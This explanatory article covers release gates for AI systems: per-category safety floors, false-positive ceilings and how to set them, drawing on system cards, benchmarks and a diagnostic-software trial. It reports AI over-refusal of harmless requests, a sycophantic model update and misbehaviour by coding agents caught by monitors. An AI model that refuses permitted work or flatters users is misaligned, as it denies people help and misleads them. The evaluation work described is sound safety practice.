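# Release gates for safety-critical AI: per-category performance floors and false-positive ceilings

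## What a release gate checks

A release gate is a set of tests, with limits fixed in advance, that a changed AI system must pass before its developer releases it to users. The changed system is called the candidate, and the version it would replace, usually the one in production, is called the baseline. A regression is a drop in performance from the baseline to the candidate on something that worked before. Software teams have long used such gates to keep broken code out of production. Large language models are harder to test this way because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and an update that improves the average can still break one kind of task.

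A release gate for a safety-critical system scores the system separately on each category of input, such as self-harm or harassment, or a patient subgroup in a medical product. Each category has a floor, the lowest score that permits release. The gate also sets a ceiling on the share of harmless inputs that the system may wrongly refuse, block or flag.

Take a hypothetical assistant, the running example from here on. Its developer has sorted harmful requests into ten categories and written 400 test prompts for each. The floor is 95% safe responses in every category. The developer has also collected 10,000 harmless requests, and the ceiling is 0.5% of them wrongly refused. A candidate ships only if it meets all ten floors and the ceiling. Nobody averages the categories, so an excellent score on harassment cannot make up for a miss on self-harm. (How far a score on 400 prompts can be trusted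 is a statistical question of its own.)

### Leaderboards, capability tests and monitoring

A release gate is a pass-or-fail check on one candidate model. A model can top a leaderboard, which ranks many models on the same questions but has no pass mark, and still fail the gate. NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates*, the manual for a tool that automates such decisions, gives the example of a quantized model, a copy with its weights stored at lower precision to save memory. The copy may keep its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, while its mathematical reasoning gets worse.

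This kind of release gate measures how the system behaves in the form users will get, with its safeguards on. A model that can write a phishing kit may still pass if it reliably refuses to. A test of dangerous capabilities instead measures the most a model can do, for instance in breaking into computers, so evaluators often disable or work around its refusals.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes release gates for companies that build on other firms' hosted models. It argues that "detection alone is not governance". Monitoring after release can show that a model's outputs have drifted, but somebody must still have decided which drift matters, how much of it is tolerable and what to do beyond that point. Under the proposed gates, the company writes those decisions down in advance as measurable limits for each category of risk, and a breach blocks the update until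 someone has reviewed it.

Monitoring is still necessary because some faults only appear in live traffic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to load balancing raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic was already using benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial deployments to small groups, but its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting. The company said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

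### Harmful or harmless, flagged or passed

Floors and ceilings both come out of one small table. Consider a safety classifier, a program that gives each input a score for harmfulness and flags every input that scores above an operating threshold. Each test input is in truth either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or lets it pass. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful, and the results are these:

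| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| Harmless | 18 (false positives) | 882 (true negatives) |

Three rates follow from the four cells:

- Recall, the share of harmful inputs that the classifier catches, is true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 90/100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, is false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives) = 18/900, or 2%.
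- Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are in fact harmful, is true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 90/108, or about 83%.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the table, so neither depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless inputs. Precision uses both rows, so it falls when harmless inputs become more common, even if the classifier hasn't changed. A classifier's floor is therefore normally a minimum recall within a category, and its ceiling is a maximum false-positive rate.

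The same table works for a chat model that refuses requests, with "refused" in place of "flagged". Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, count refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Refusing a safe request is called over-refusal, and it is a false positive.

The fit is imperfect in the top row, though. A model that does not refuse a harmful request may still respond safely, by asking what the user intends or by offering a harmless alternative. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) accordingly keeps refusal and harm as separate labels, so that a response without a refusal does not automatically count as compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, sort every response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance,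 and then compute two rates:

- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)
- harmful-compliance rate = P(unsafe response | harmful prompt)

The running example works the same way. Its floor counts safe responses, whether or not they are refusals, so "at least 95% safe" is the same limit as "at most 5% harmful compliance". Its ceiling counts refusals only.

### Why each limit needs the other

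A gate with only floors or only ceilings would release a useless assistant. An assistant that refuses everything would score 100% in all ten categories of the example and meet any floor, while one that refuses nothing would have a false-positive rate of zero and meet any ceiling.

Real models come closer to these extremes than one might expect. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models with openly available weights on several benchmarks, among them OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. On that benchmark Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to only 0.30% of harmful prompts but refused 11.12% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused just 0.26% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 29.71% of harmful ones. Floors alone would wave the first model through, and a ceiling alone would do the same for the second. (The comparison with the example's 0.5% is loose,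 since ordinary requests are easier to recognise as harmless than OR-Bench's are.)

Frequent refusal does not guarantee safety. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe responses to 11.70% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 0.16% of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, there was almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03). The harmful-compliance figures are less reliable because Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, which agreed much more on over-refusal than on harm. Still, the models vary far too widely to infer one rate from the other.

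Within a single model the two rates are much less independent. Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the test requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. They then separated two things that a refusal rate mixes together. With H for the share of unsafe requests refused, FA for the share of safe requests refused, and z for the function that converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, they computed

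- d′ = z(H) − z(FA), which measures how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones;
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)], which measures how reluctant it is to refuse at all.

A model that refuses more of everything has a lower c and much the same d′. Only a higher d′ means it has become better at telling the requests apart. In all 13 models, system prompts that stressed refusing gave a lower c than prompts that stressed answering (0.30 against 0.55 on average). The effects on d′ were small and varied in direction from model to model. The three proprietary models faced only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mainly from the ten open ones. A developer who adds a stern line to the system prompt to lift a weak category over its floor will therefore most likely get more refusals of every sort, and a gate without a false-positive ceiling would record that as an improvement.

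A team can set a fixed limit for either recall or false positives and then optimize the other. GitHub scans code repositories for passwords and keys published by accident, and it built a language-model filter to reduce false alarms. As GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* explains, the team chose the configuration that removed the most false positives while keeping recall within a preset limit. Suppressing the alert for a real key can do more damage than asking a developer to check an unnecessary one. The filter removed 95% of the false positives in the offline test set with recall inside the limit. A team more worried about missed harm can instead maximize recall under a fixed false-positive ceiling.

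### Absolute and relative limits

The limits in the running example are absolute, so the 95% limit stays the same however the previous version performed. A relative limit depends on the baseline's performance. Common software supports both types. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, has a "value threshold", which sets a lower bound, an upper bound or both, and a "change threshold", which limits the difference or ratio between candidate and baseline. Users can also request results for separate slices of the data, such as age groups. MLflow, which developers use to track their models, also has both types of limit.

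An absolute floor and a relative limit each miss failures that the other catches. Suppose the baseline gives safe responses to 99% of self-harm prompts and the candidate to 95.5%. The candidate clears the absolute floor, although unsafe responses have more than quadrupled, from 1% to 4.5%. A relative limit of one percentage point would block it. If the baseline is only 80%, a candidate at 79.5% satisfies the relative limit even though its performance is far too low. Using both checks catches both failures, but small losses can still accumulate if the relative limit is reset against a new baseline at every release.

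NVIDIA's tool uses the term "absolute drop" for a drop measured against the baseline, so its limit is relative in the sense used here. "Absolute" means only that the drop is in percentage points rather than a proportion of the baseline score. The difference matters when scores are low. A one-point loss is 1.25% of a baseline score of 80%, but a tenth of a baseline score of 10%. NVIDIA therefore suggests a second limit, proportional to the baseline, for tests on which the baseline scores poorly.

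Developers often report safety results relative to an earlier model. The model card (a document published alongside a model) for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives automated safety scores as changes from Gemini 3.6 Flash. Text safety worsened slightly, by 1.17 percentage points on a measure where lower is better, and the card describes the two models as similar overall. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* prints improvements in green and regressions in red. These figures show whether a category improved or worsened, but not how often the model responds unsafely. A reported regression is part of a release gate only if someone set a limit on its size in advance.

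### Blocking and advisory tests

A gate can include tests that cannot stop a release. NVIDIA sorts tests into "critical" and "supporting", which can both block a release, and "advisory", whose results appear in the output but never change the verdict. In its sample policy, a critical test's score may fall up to one percentage point below the baseline, and a supporting test's score up to 1.5 points. A missing result for a required test gives a NO-GO verdict, just as a failure does, and too little data gives INCONCLUSIVE. The rule on missing results is worth copying because without it, a team could get a release past a difficult test simply by not running it.

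Some gates leave room for judgement between pass and fail. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, reports on one that vetted more than 20 internal releases of a marketing assistant. The build had to

- complete at least 80% of its tasks;
- keep track of the context in at least 90% of multi-step research conversations;
- answer within 15 seconds in 95% of cases;
- pass at least 95% of safety tests;
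- cite evidence in at least 80% of the answers that needed it.

A build that met all five limits went forward. The gate rejected any build that fell below 70% of any target (for safety, the cutoff was 66.5%), and engineers decided what to do with builds in between. If a team releases one of those in-between builds, the recorded decision to do so is a waiver. The gate rejected two builds, both for missing evidence.

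This gate is incomplete by the standard of the running example. It has a single safety score, not one for each category of harm, and no ceiling on false positives. A wrongful refusal would presumably count as a failed task, but the gate allows one task in five to fail, so an assistant could wrongly refuse considerably more requests before anyone had to act.

### Which changes need a gate

A release gate should run when the weights change, whether through fresh training, fine-tuning or compression, and also when other parts of the system change. GitHub reran its evaluation after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model, the way the input was built or the surrounding logic. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a frozen set of tests, including a check for weakened refusals, whenever the model version, prompt templates, retrieval method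 or underlying documents change significantly.

System prompts need particular scrutiny because they are easy to edit. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a test that deleted key safety constraints from the prompt of a system that handles support tickets. The share of outputs that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and by 93 on another, and the gate failed the candidate both times. The gate also failed a milder edit that lowered compliance by only two percentage points on the second set.

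Accidental damage is harder to catch. In April 2026 Anthropic added a limit on message length to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the limit four days after shipping it and promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every later change to that prompt.

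A safety classifier needs a gate whenever someone retrains it, replaces it, or changes its operating threshold. Changing the threshold involves no training, but it can change every cell of the two-by-two table. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same.

The last component is the serving software, which runs the model and delivers its answers. On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the code that picks each next word from the model's probabilities. The rewrite exposed a compiler fault that sometimes made the system drop the most probable word, even though the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic reported this as a loss of quality, not safety, but a model produces refusals word by word like any other answer, so such a fault could damage them too. Such changes are also among the most likely to go live without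 passing a safety gate, because the engineers who make them do not think of themselves as changing the model.

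## Choosing the categories and the floor for each

An average over many kinds of harm can stay high while one kind gets much worse. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Its system card (the safety report a developer publishes alongside a model) compares it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on a standard set of harmful requests in seven languages. Mythos Preview gave a harmless response 97.84% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 99.27% of the time. Almost the whole gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances.

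| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses, standard set | 99.27% | 97.84% |
| Failures on controlled substances | under 5% | over 25% |
| Harmless responses, harder set | 99.19% | 99.14% |
| Benign requests refused, standard set | 0.71% | 0.06% |

A drop of more than 20 points in one category lowered the overall rate by only 1.43 points, so that category made up at most about 7% of the test (1.43 ÷ 20). Mythos Preview would clear the running example's 95% floor by almost three points if the floor applied to the average, but would miss it by more than 20 points on controlled substances alone.

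Anthropic had only just added the controlled-substances category, and its harder set of prompts contained none on the subject. The two models performed almost equally on that set, so a developer who relied on it would have found no regression.

Mythos Preview also refused far fewer benign requests than Opus 4.6. This is probably not because it became more permissive overall, since that should have made its answers in other categories worse, and they mostly held steady. The average refusal rate can also hide higher refusal rates on particular topics. In a separate test of political even-handedness, Mythos Preview refused 13.5% of the requests and Opus 4.6 refused 4.0%.

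### How developers draw the categories

Most developers start from their content policy. AILuminate, a public safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, defines twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, privacy and unqualified specialist advice. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a response counts as defamation only if it is both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. With a looser definition, two graders could score the same answer differently, and whether a model met the floor could depend on who graded it.

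A policy area can still include both trivial and grave failures, so some developers also grade failures by severity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of misbehaviour in the company's coding agents, with each incident rated from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, in several categories, but nearly all of the misbehaviour was low-severity. The rate at severity 3 was 0.01% for both models, and neither produced an incident at severity 4. A gate that counted every incident equally would record a regression here. With separate limits for each severity level, a developer could tolerate a small rise in the least severe incidents while allowing no rise in the most severe.

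Language is another way to divide a test. Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 98.37% of harmful requests in English and 99.59% in Hindi. It also refused 0.39% of benign requests in English and 1.11% in Hindi. It was therefore almost three times as likely to refuse a benign request in Hindi as in English, and an average over seven languages would not show the separate rates.

Developers can also divide a test by type of user. Medical trials compare patients by age, sex and ethnicity. AILuminate uses prompts written as if by two types of user, one naive and one who knows a little about getting past safeguards.

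Conversation length can matter more than any of these. In single exchanges about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly 99.41% of the time and Mythos Preview 99.58%, a difference within the margin of error. In longer conversations, Opus 4.6 responded appropriately throughout only 64% of the time (±14 points), while Mythos Preview did so 94% of the time (±7). A gate that used only single-turn prompts would have missed Opus 4.6's weakness and Mythos Preview's improvement on it.

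The two tests use different prompts and grading, so length does not explain all of the drop from 99.41% to 64%. Anthropic warns against comparing risk areas within its multi-turn tests because their rubrics and difficulty differ. For the same reason, a 95% floor could be easy to meet in a category with a lenient rubric and nearly impossible in one with a harsh rubric, so each category needs a floor chosen for its own test.

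Dividing categories more finely requires more test prompts. The running example has ten categories of 400 prompts, or 4,000 in all. Dividing each category by seven languages, and again into single and multi-turn conversations, produces 140 cells. The developer would need 56,000 prompts to keep 400 in each cell. If the total stays at 4,000, each cell gets about 28, and a single failure lowers its score by 3.6 points. A cell would then meet a 95% floor with one failure (96.4%) and miss it with two (92.9%), which makes the score too coarse to base a release on.

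Anthropic tests the political even-handedness of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. That is plenty for an overall score, but an average of nine pairs per topic is far too few to set a floor for each. AILuminate's official test has 12,000 private prompts for twelve categories, enough for about 1,000 per category. A sensible compromise is to set floors for the policy areas first and subdivide only where there is reason to expect a difference. Anthropic's figures clearly justify a separate floor for long conversations about self-harm.

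### Splitting, merging and missing categories

Moving the boundary between two categories can turn a fail into a pass without any change to the model. Suppose the example's self-harm category has 300 prompts about suicide and self-injury and 100 about eating disorders. The candidate responds safely to 297 of the 300 and 84 of the 100. That is 381 out of 400, or 95.25%, which clears the 95% floor. If the developer splits the category, the eating-disorder part scores 84%, which is below the floor and blocks the release.

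Splitting a category while keeping the same floor can only make a gate stricter. If both parts reach 95%, the whole must too, but the whole can reach 95% while one part falls short. Merging categories can only make the gate looser, because a large, easy group of prompts can make up for a small, hard one. The developer should therefore set the category boundaries before seeing the candidate's results.

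Anthropic both split and merged categories for Mythos Preview. It moved the eating-disorder prompts from its suicide and self-harm set into a larger set of their own. The model scored 98.20% on eating disorders, compared with 99.58% on suicide and self-harm. Anthropic also merged its tests of child grooming and child sexualization into one category, to match a revised internal policy that was meant to cover these harms more completely. Merging categories removes their separate floors, so a developer who does this should keep reporting results for each original category, even though the merger may well be good policy.

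After either change, a baseline's published score on the old category is a poor guide to how it would do on the new one, so the developer has to run the baseline again to make a fair comparison. Anthropic reran its earlier models on the new sets and found that Opus 4.6 failed less than 5% of the time on controlled substances.

A failure in one category can also be counted against another. AILuminate classifies each response by the hazard of its prompt, so if a prompt about defamation elicits an answer that helps someone commit fraud, the failure counts against defamation.

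Some harms have no category and no test prompts, so a floor cannot catch them. MLCommons excludes from AILuminate hazards that appear only over a longer context or repeated interaction, such as bias, because the benchmark tests one prompt and one response at a time. When OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025, it had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty.

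A catch-all category helps somewhat. OpenAI tested this on the automated monitor that looks for misbehaviour in its coding agents. For each known kind of misbehaviour, it removed all or nearly all of the description from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again. Of the incidents that the full monitor had rated at severity 3, 95% still got at least a 2, but fewer than half still got a 3. Human reviewers mainly look at incidents rated 3 or 4, so they would not usually have seen most of these. Failures in a release gate's "other" category would probably be underrated too, which is a reason to have people read the borderline cases there as well as the worst ones.

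### Starting from tolerated harm

After choosing the categories, a developer needs to set a floor for each. It can derive the floor from the amount of harm it will tolerate, the score of a reference system or the previous release, or a rule that no failure is acceptable. These methods can give different floors for the same category.

A developer who starts from harm estimates how many conversations of a given kind the system will handle and how bad a failure would be. Over a million sensitive conversations, a 99% floor allows 10,000 failures, and the running example's 95% floor allows 50,000.

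With N for the number of conversations, h for the average harm per failure and H for the most harm the developer will accept, the lowest acceptable safe-response rate is

floor = 1 − H ÷ (N × h)

Suppose one failure in 50 leads to serious harm, so h = 0.02 serious cases per failure. Then 10,000 failures mean 200 serious cases. A developer who will accept at most ten can allow only 500 failures in the million, which raises the floor to 99.95%. If usage doubles, the permitted failure rate must halve to keep the harm constant, and the floor becomes 99.975%.

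This is the only one of the four methods that starts with what happens to users, and it shows that a number like 95% means little without a count of conversations. Its weakness is its inputs. Developers can count conversations, but nobody has a good figure for how often a bad answer about self-harm leads to an injury, and a tenfold error in h changes the number of permitted failures tenfold. Someone must also choose H, which can't be settled with statistics. Still, even a rough estimate lets people see and challenge the assumptions behind a floor, which they can't do if they are given only the 95%.

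A strict floor also requires a large test. With 400 prompts, one failure gives a score of 99.75%, so a 99.95% floor allows no failures. A strict floor can also increase over-refusal. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Hard prompts and real traffic

The calculation works only if the test resembles the conversations it stands for, and most safety tests are much harder than real conversations. A failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts applies only to those prompts, so multiplying it by the number of users gives a meaningless total.

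OpenAI reports failure rates for GPT-5.5 on both difficult conversations and ordinary traffic. Its Production Benchmarks use conversations that represent challenging examples from real use. OpenAI built them around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, because its older tests had become too easy to show further progress. GPT-5.5 avoided disallowed output in 82.2% of the harassment conversations and failed in the other 17.8%. OpenAI separately estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns in ordinary traffic would break its harassment policy, which is less than 1/300 of the benchmark failure rate.

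The two figures are compatible because their denominators differ. If GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the time on conversations as hard as the benchmark's and never failed elsewhere, those conversations would need to make up only about 0.3% of turns to produce the 0.056% rate (0.056 ÷ 17.8). A developer who mistook the benchmark's 82.2% for a real-world success rate would expect 178,000 violations per million turns, while OpenAI's estimate implies about 560.

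OpenAI made the estimate from de-identified conversations that broadly represented recent traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It deleted the last reply in each, had GPT-5.5 write a new one, and automatically labelled the new replies that potentially violated a policy. This measures the model without OpenAI's other safeguards, so the company expects the real rate to be lower.

OpenAI calls the method experimental and acknowledges that its biases are sometimes significant. Even when GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrote its own replies, the rates differed from those in the original traffic. Traffic also changes over time. Because the new model writes only the last turn, the method cannot capture violations that would result from the new model's own earlier replies. Rare harms also require huge samples. At a rate of 0.056%, 10,000 turns would contain five or six violations, and a much rarer harm might not appear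 at all. OpenAI's earlier research found the method good enough to predict whether a model's true rates would rise very sharply, but a floor of 99.95% requires more precision than that.

Hard prompts are better for finding regressions because they produce enough failures to count. But a set built from the failures of older models is biased, because it is unusually hard for those models. A candidate with different weaknesses can score better on it without being safer overall. It makes most sense for a release gate to set a relative limit on the hard prompts and an absolute limit on the estimate from traffic. An absolute floor on hard prompts can still be useful, as long as nobody treats it as a guarantee of how the model will perform for users.

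### The IDx-DR trial

Medical regulators have more experience with floors tested on the sort of people a system will serve. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The investigators enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices in 2017. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed pictures, which an independent reading centre used to decide who had the disease. A contractor locked the software before the study and denied the manufacturer access to it until the study was over.

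The endpoints, fixed in advance and discussed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and the trial succeeded only if the software met both. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the software correctly identifies as healthy, so a minimum of 82.5% is equivalent to a false-positive ceiling of 17.5%.

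Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected it in 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The FDA then authorized IDx-DR. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the result.

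The IDx-DR trial had to statistically rule out a sensitivity below 75% or a specificity below 77.5%. The investigators used 85% and 82.5% as the performance they hoped to see when they calculated how many patients they needed, and they attribute those figures to expected enrolment as well as regulatory requirements. The confidence interval for sensitivity lies entirely above 75% but includes 85%, so the trial gives good evidence that IDx-DR catches more than three-quarters of cases, though its true sensitivity could be somewhat below 85%. Anyone who writes a floor has to specify whether the measured score or the lower end of its confidence interval must clear it, because the difference here is ten points.

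The trial had to show that sensitivity was above 75%. That minimum was already higher than the average sensitivities in three earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, in which board-certified ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand achieved 33%, 34% and 73% against the same standard. The consequences of each type of error also mattered. The investigators treat sensitivity as the patient-safety criterion because a missed case may go untreated, whereas a false alarm leads to an appointment with an eye specialist.

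In the trial, the software caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, which a single sensitivity figure would not show. The investigators found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity. But only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, so the trial can't support a floor for Asian patients. Partway through, the investigators began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough people with the disease, and they later corrected the specificity figure for the unusual mix. Developers who fill a test with hard prompts seldom make such a correction.

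An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, about ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to less skilled photography, a stricter reference standard and a less selected group of patients.

Since then, FDA has not turned any of these numbers into a general rule. The regulation for retinal diagnostic software, in eCFR's *Title 21* (the online edition of US federal regulations), contains no numerical floor. It requires manufacturers to

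- measure sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values for each condition, with confidence intervals;
- test under the expected conditions of use;
- measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera;
- have a protocol that describes how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The protocol in the last item comes close to a rule about when a release gate must run.

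Performance goals now come with each application. Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc.*, a copy of FDA's 2022 clearance file for a competitor to IDx-DR, gives goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, which the lower bound of the confidence interval had to exceed. The comparable figures for IDx-DR were lower, at 75% and 77.5%. Aeye's software detected the disease in 53 of the 57 people who had it, a sensitivity of 93% with a lower bound of 83.3%, just over a point above the goal. With only 57 cases in the category that matters most, one more missed patient would have reduced the lower bound to about 81% by the same formula, and the trial would have failed.

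### Borrowing a floor from a reference system

AILuminate grades a chat system on the share of its responses that violate the benchmark's rules. Most of the grades depend on how that share compares with a reference's, so they have no fixed pass mark. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the reference comes from the best-performing open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. MLCommons combines two of these models and takes the worse score of the pair. The right-hand column below shows what each grade would mean if the reference violated the rules in 2% of its responses.

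| Grade | Violating responses | If the reference is at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Very Good | less than half the reference rate | below 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times | above 3%, up to 6% |
| Poor | more than 3 times | above 6% |

MLCommons gives an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, so a developer could set "at least Good in every category" as a floor. The current scale is from version 1.0 of the safety benchmark, which has public results in English and French. MLCommons grades bare models separately from complete systems with filters. On the French test, Mistral Large with output moderation received a Very Good, and two small open models, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct, each received a Good. The results omit some prominent models, including one each from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA,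 because their developers prohibited benchmarking or asked to be left out.

A floor based on a reference is known to be attainable, because an existing system has already reached it. But it may still be too low. If the best small models gave violating responses to 10% of the prompts in some category, a system at 15% would still get a Good, however much harm its violating responses could do.

The floor also moves when the reference changes. A system that violates the rules 2% of the time gets a Good if the reference does too. If better small models bring the reference down to 1%, the same system has twice the reference rate and drops to Fair. This puts useful pressure on an industry, but a developer comparing its own releases should freeze the reference for a stated period. Otherwise it won't know whether a grade changed because of the model or the reference.

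MLCommons cautions that a good result shows only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. The prompts are artificial and simulate users who are at most moderately skilled at getting around safeguards. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models were graded Good or Very Good under normal use, but every model tested did worse against prompts designed to break its safeguards. MLCommons is developing a separate benchmark for such attacks, which was still a draft at version 0.5.

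### The previous release, less a margin

The most convenient reference is the developer's own last release. Each floor is then a relative limit, such as one percentage point below that release's score. No one has to estimate harm or find a suitable outside system, and both versions take the same test, even if it is too hard or too easy.

FDA accepted evidence of this kind in 2022, when it cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR as substantially equivalent to version 2.0. Innolitics' *K213037 · Digital Diagnostics, Inc.*, a copy of the clearance file, describes a retrospective study that reused data from the original trial. In that study, the new version had a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07%. Reusing the same patients keeps differences between patient groups from affecting the comparison.

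A weak baseline makes for a weak floor, as with Opus 4.6's 64% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. For strong baselines, the trouble is the margin. In single-turn child-safety tests, Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.86% of harmful requests, so it failed on 0.14%. One point less is 98.86%, a failure rate of 1.14%, or about eight times as many failures. In a category this good, it is better to limit the ratio of failures than the difference in scores. A rule of "no more than 1.5 times the baseline's failure rate" would put the floor at 99.79%, though a test would need thousands of prompts to distinguish that from 99.86%. (Checking that a loss lies within the margin, given the noise in the sample, is the job of a non-inferiority test.)

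The developer also has to specify which configurations of the model it is comparing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports some regressions in how that model responds to users who discuss suicide and self-harm, and says that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely addressed them. The model might therefore miss a relative floor on its own but meet it with the new prompt. Customers who use the model through other products, with their own system prompts, would not automatically get the same protection. The floor should apply to every configuration the developer intends to ship.

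### No failures at all

For the most serious harms, a developer may refuse to name a tolerable failure rate, because it would be hard to defend a policy that allows the model to produce sexual material about children once in every thousand requests. The apparent solution is a floor of 100%.

On current evidence, a floor of zero violations would block every model. In Anthropic's single-turn child-safety tests, Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 99.87% of harmful requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.95% and Opus 4.6 to 99.86%. Even AILuminate's highest grade only requires a violation rate below 0.1%, a limit MLCommons set beyond the reach of systems that existed when it designed the scale.

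A zero-failure rule is also only as strict as the test is long. Consider a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand. Its chance of getting through a test of n prompts without a failure is 0.999 to the power n:

| Prompts in the test | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% |

The same model almost always passes the short test and almost never passes the long one. Adding prompts to make the test more thorough makes the gate harder to pass, so a team under pressure to release has a reason to keep the test short. A developer that adopts the rule also has to fix the number of prompts.

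Grading errors can also make a safe model look unsafe. If an automatic grader wrongly marks one safe response in a thousand as unsafe, a perfect model has only a 37% chance of a clean result on 1,000 prompts. Such errors are likely because graders tuned to miss as little harm as possible, such as AILuminate's, raise more false alarms.

The rule becomes workable if it covers only the worst failures and a person checks each one. An automatic grader can flag suspect responses, and reviewers can then decide which are real failures and how severe they are. The developer blocks the release if reviewers confirm any failure at the highest severity, and applies a numerical floor to the rest of the category. OpenAI's coding-agent results would have met such a rule, since no incident reached severity 4. But even after a clean result, failures too rare for the test to find could still happen many times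 in a system with millions of users.

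## Setting a ceiling on false positives

A developer can often meet a higher floor by making the system refuse or flag more, but this also affects more people with harmless requests. How many false positives are tolerable depends on what follows a flag. A log entry does little harm if nobody acts on it. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, though they can usually rephrase the question or look elsewhere. If a person reviews each flag, false ones waste the reviewer's time and delay review of real cases. A suspension can cut someone off from a tool they need for work, and a report to the police can put an innocent person under investigation.

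A user who sends the assistant 1,000 harmless requests a year can expect about five refusals at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which is irritating but bearable. If a single flag suspended the account, that user would have a 99.3% chance of suspension within the year (1 − 0.995^1000). Keeping that chance down to 1% would require a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000. These suspension estimates treat errors as independent, which they aren't quite. A chemistry teacher's questions resemble one another, so a classifier that flags one will probably flag others, while many users never see a refusal.

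A system can have several ceilings, with a stricter one for each harsher action. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a phishing filter with three. At most 10% of legitimate emails may go to an analyst or further, at most 1% to a specialist or further, and at most 0.5% may trigger an automatic block, which staff can undo.

The 10% ceiling looks too generous. The same paper describes a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, and treats a false-positive rate of 1% as a serious burden because it sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to review. A 10% ceiling would allow nearly 5,000. It is better to base the ceiling on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. If they can handle 500 a day and 49,500 legitimate emails arrive, the ceiling is about 1%.

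### When harm is rare

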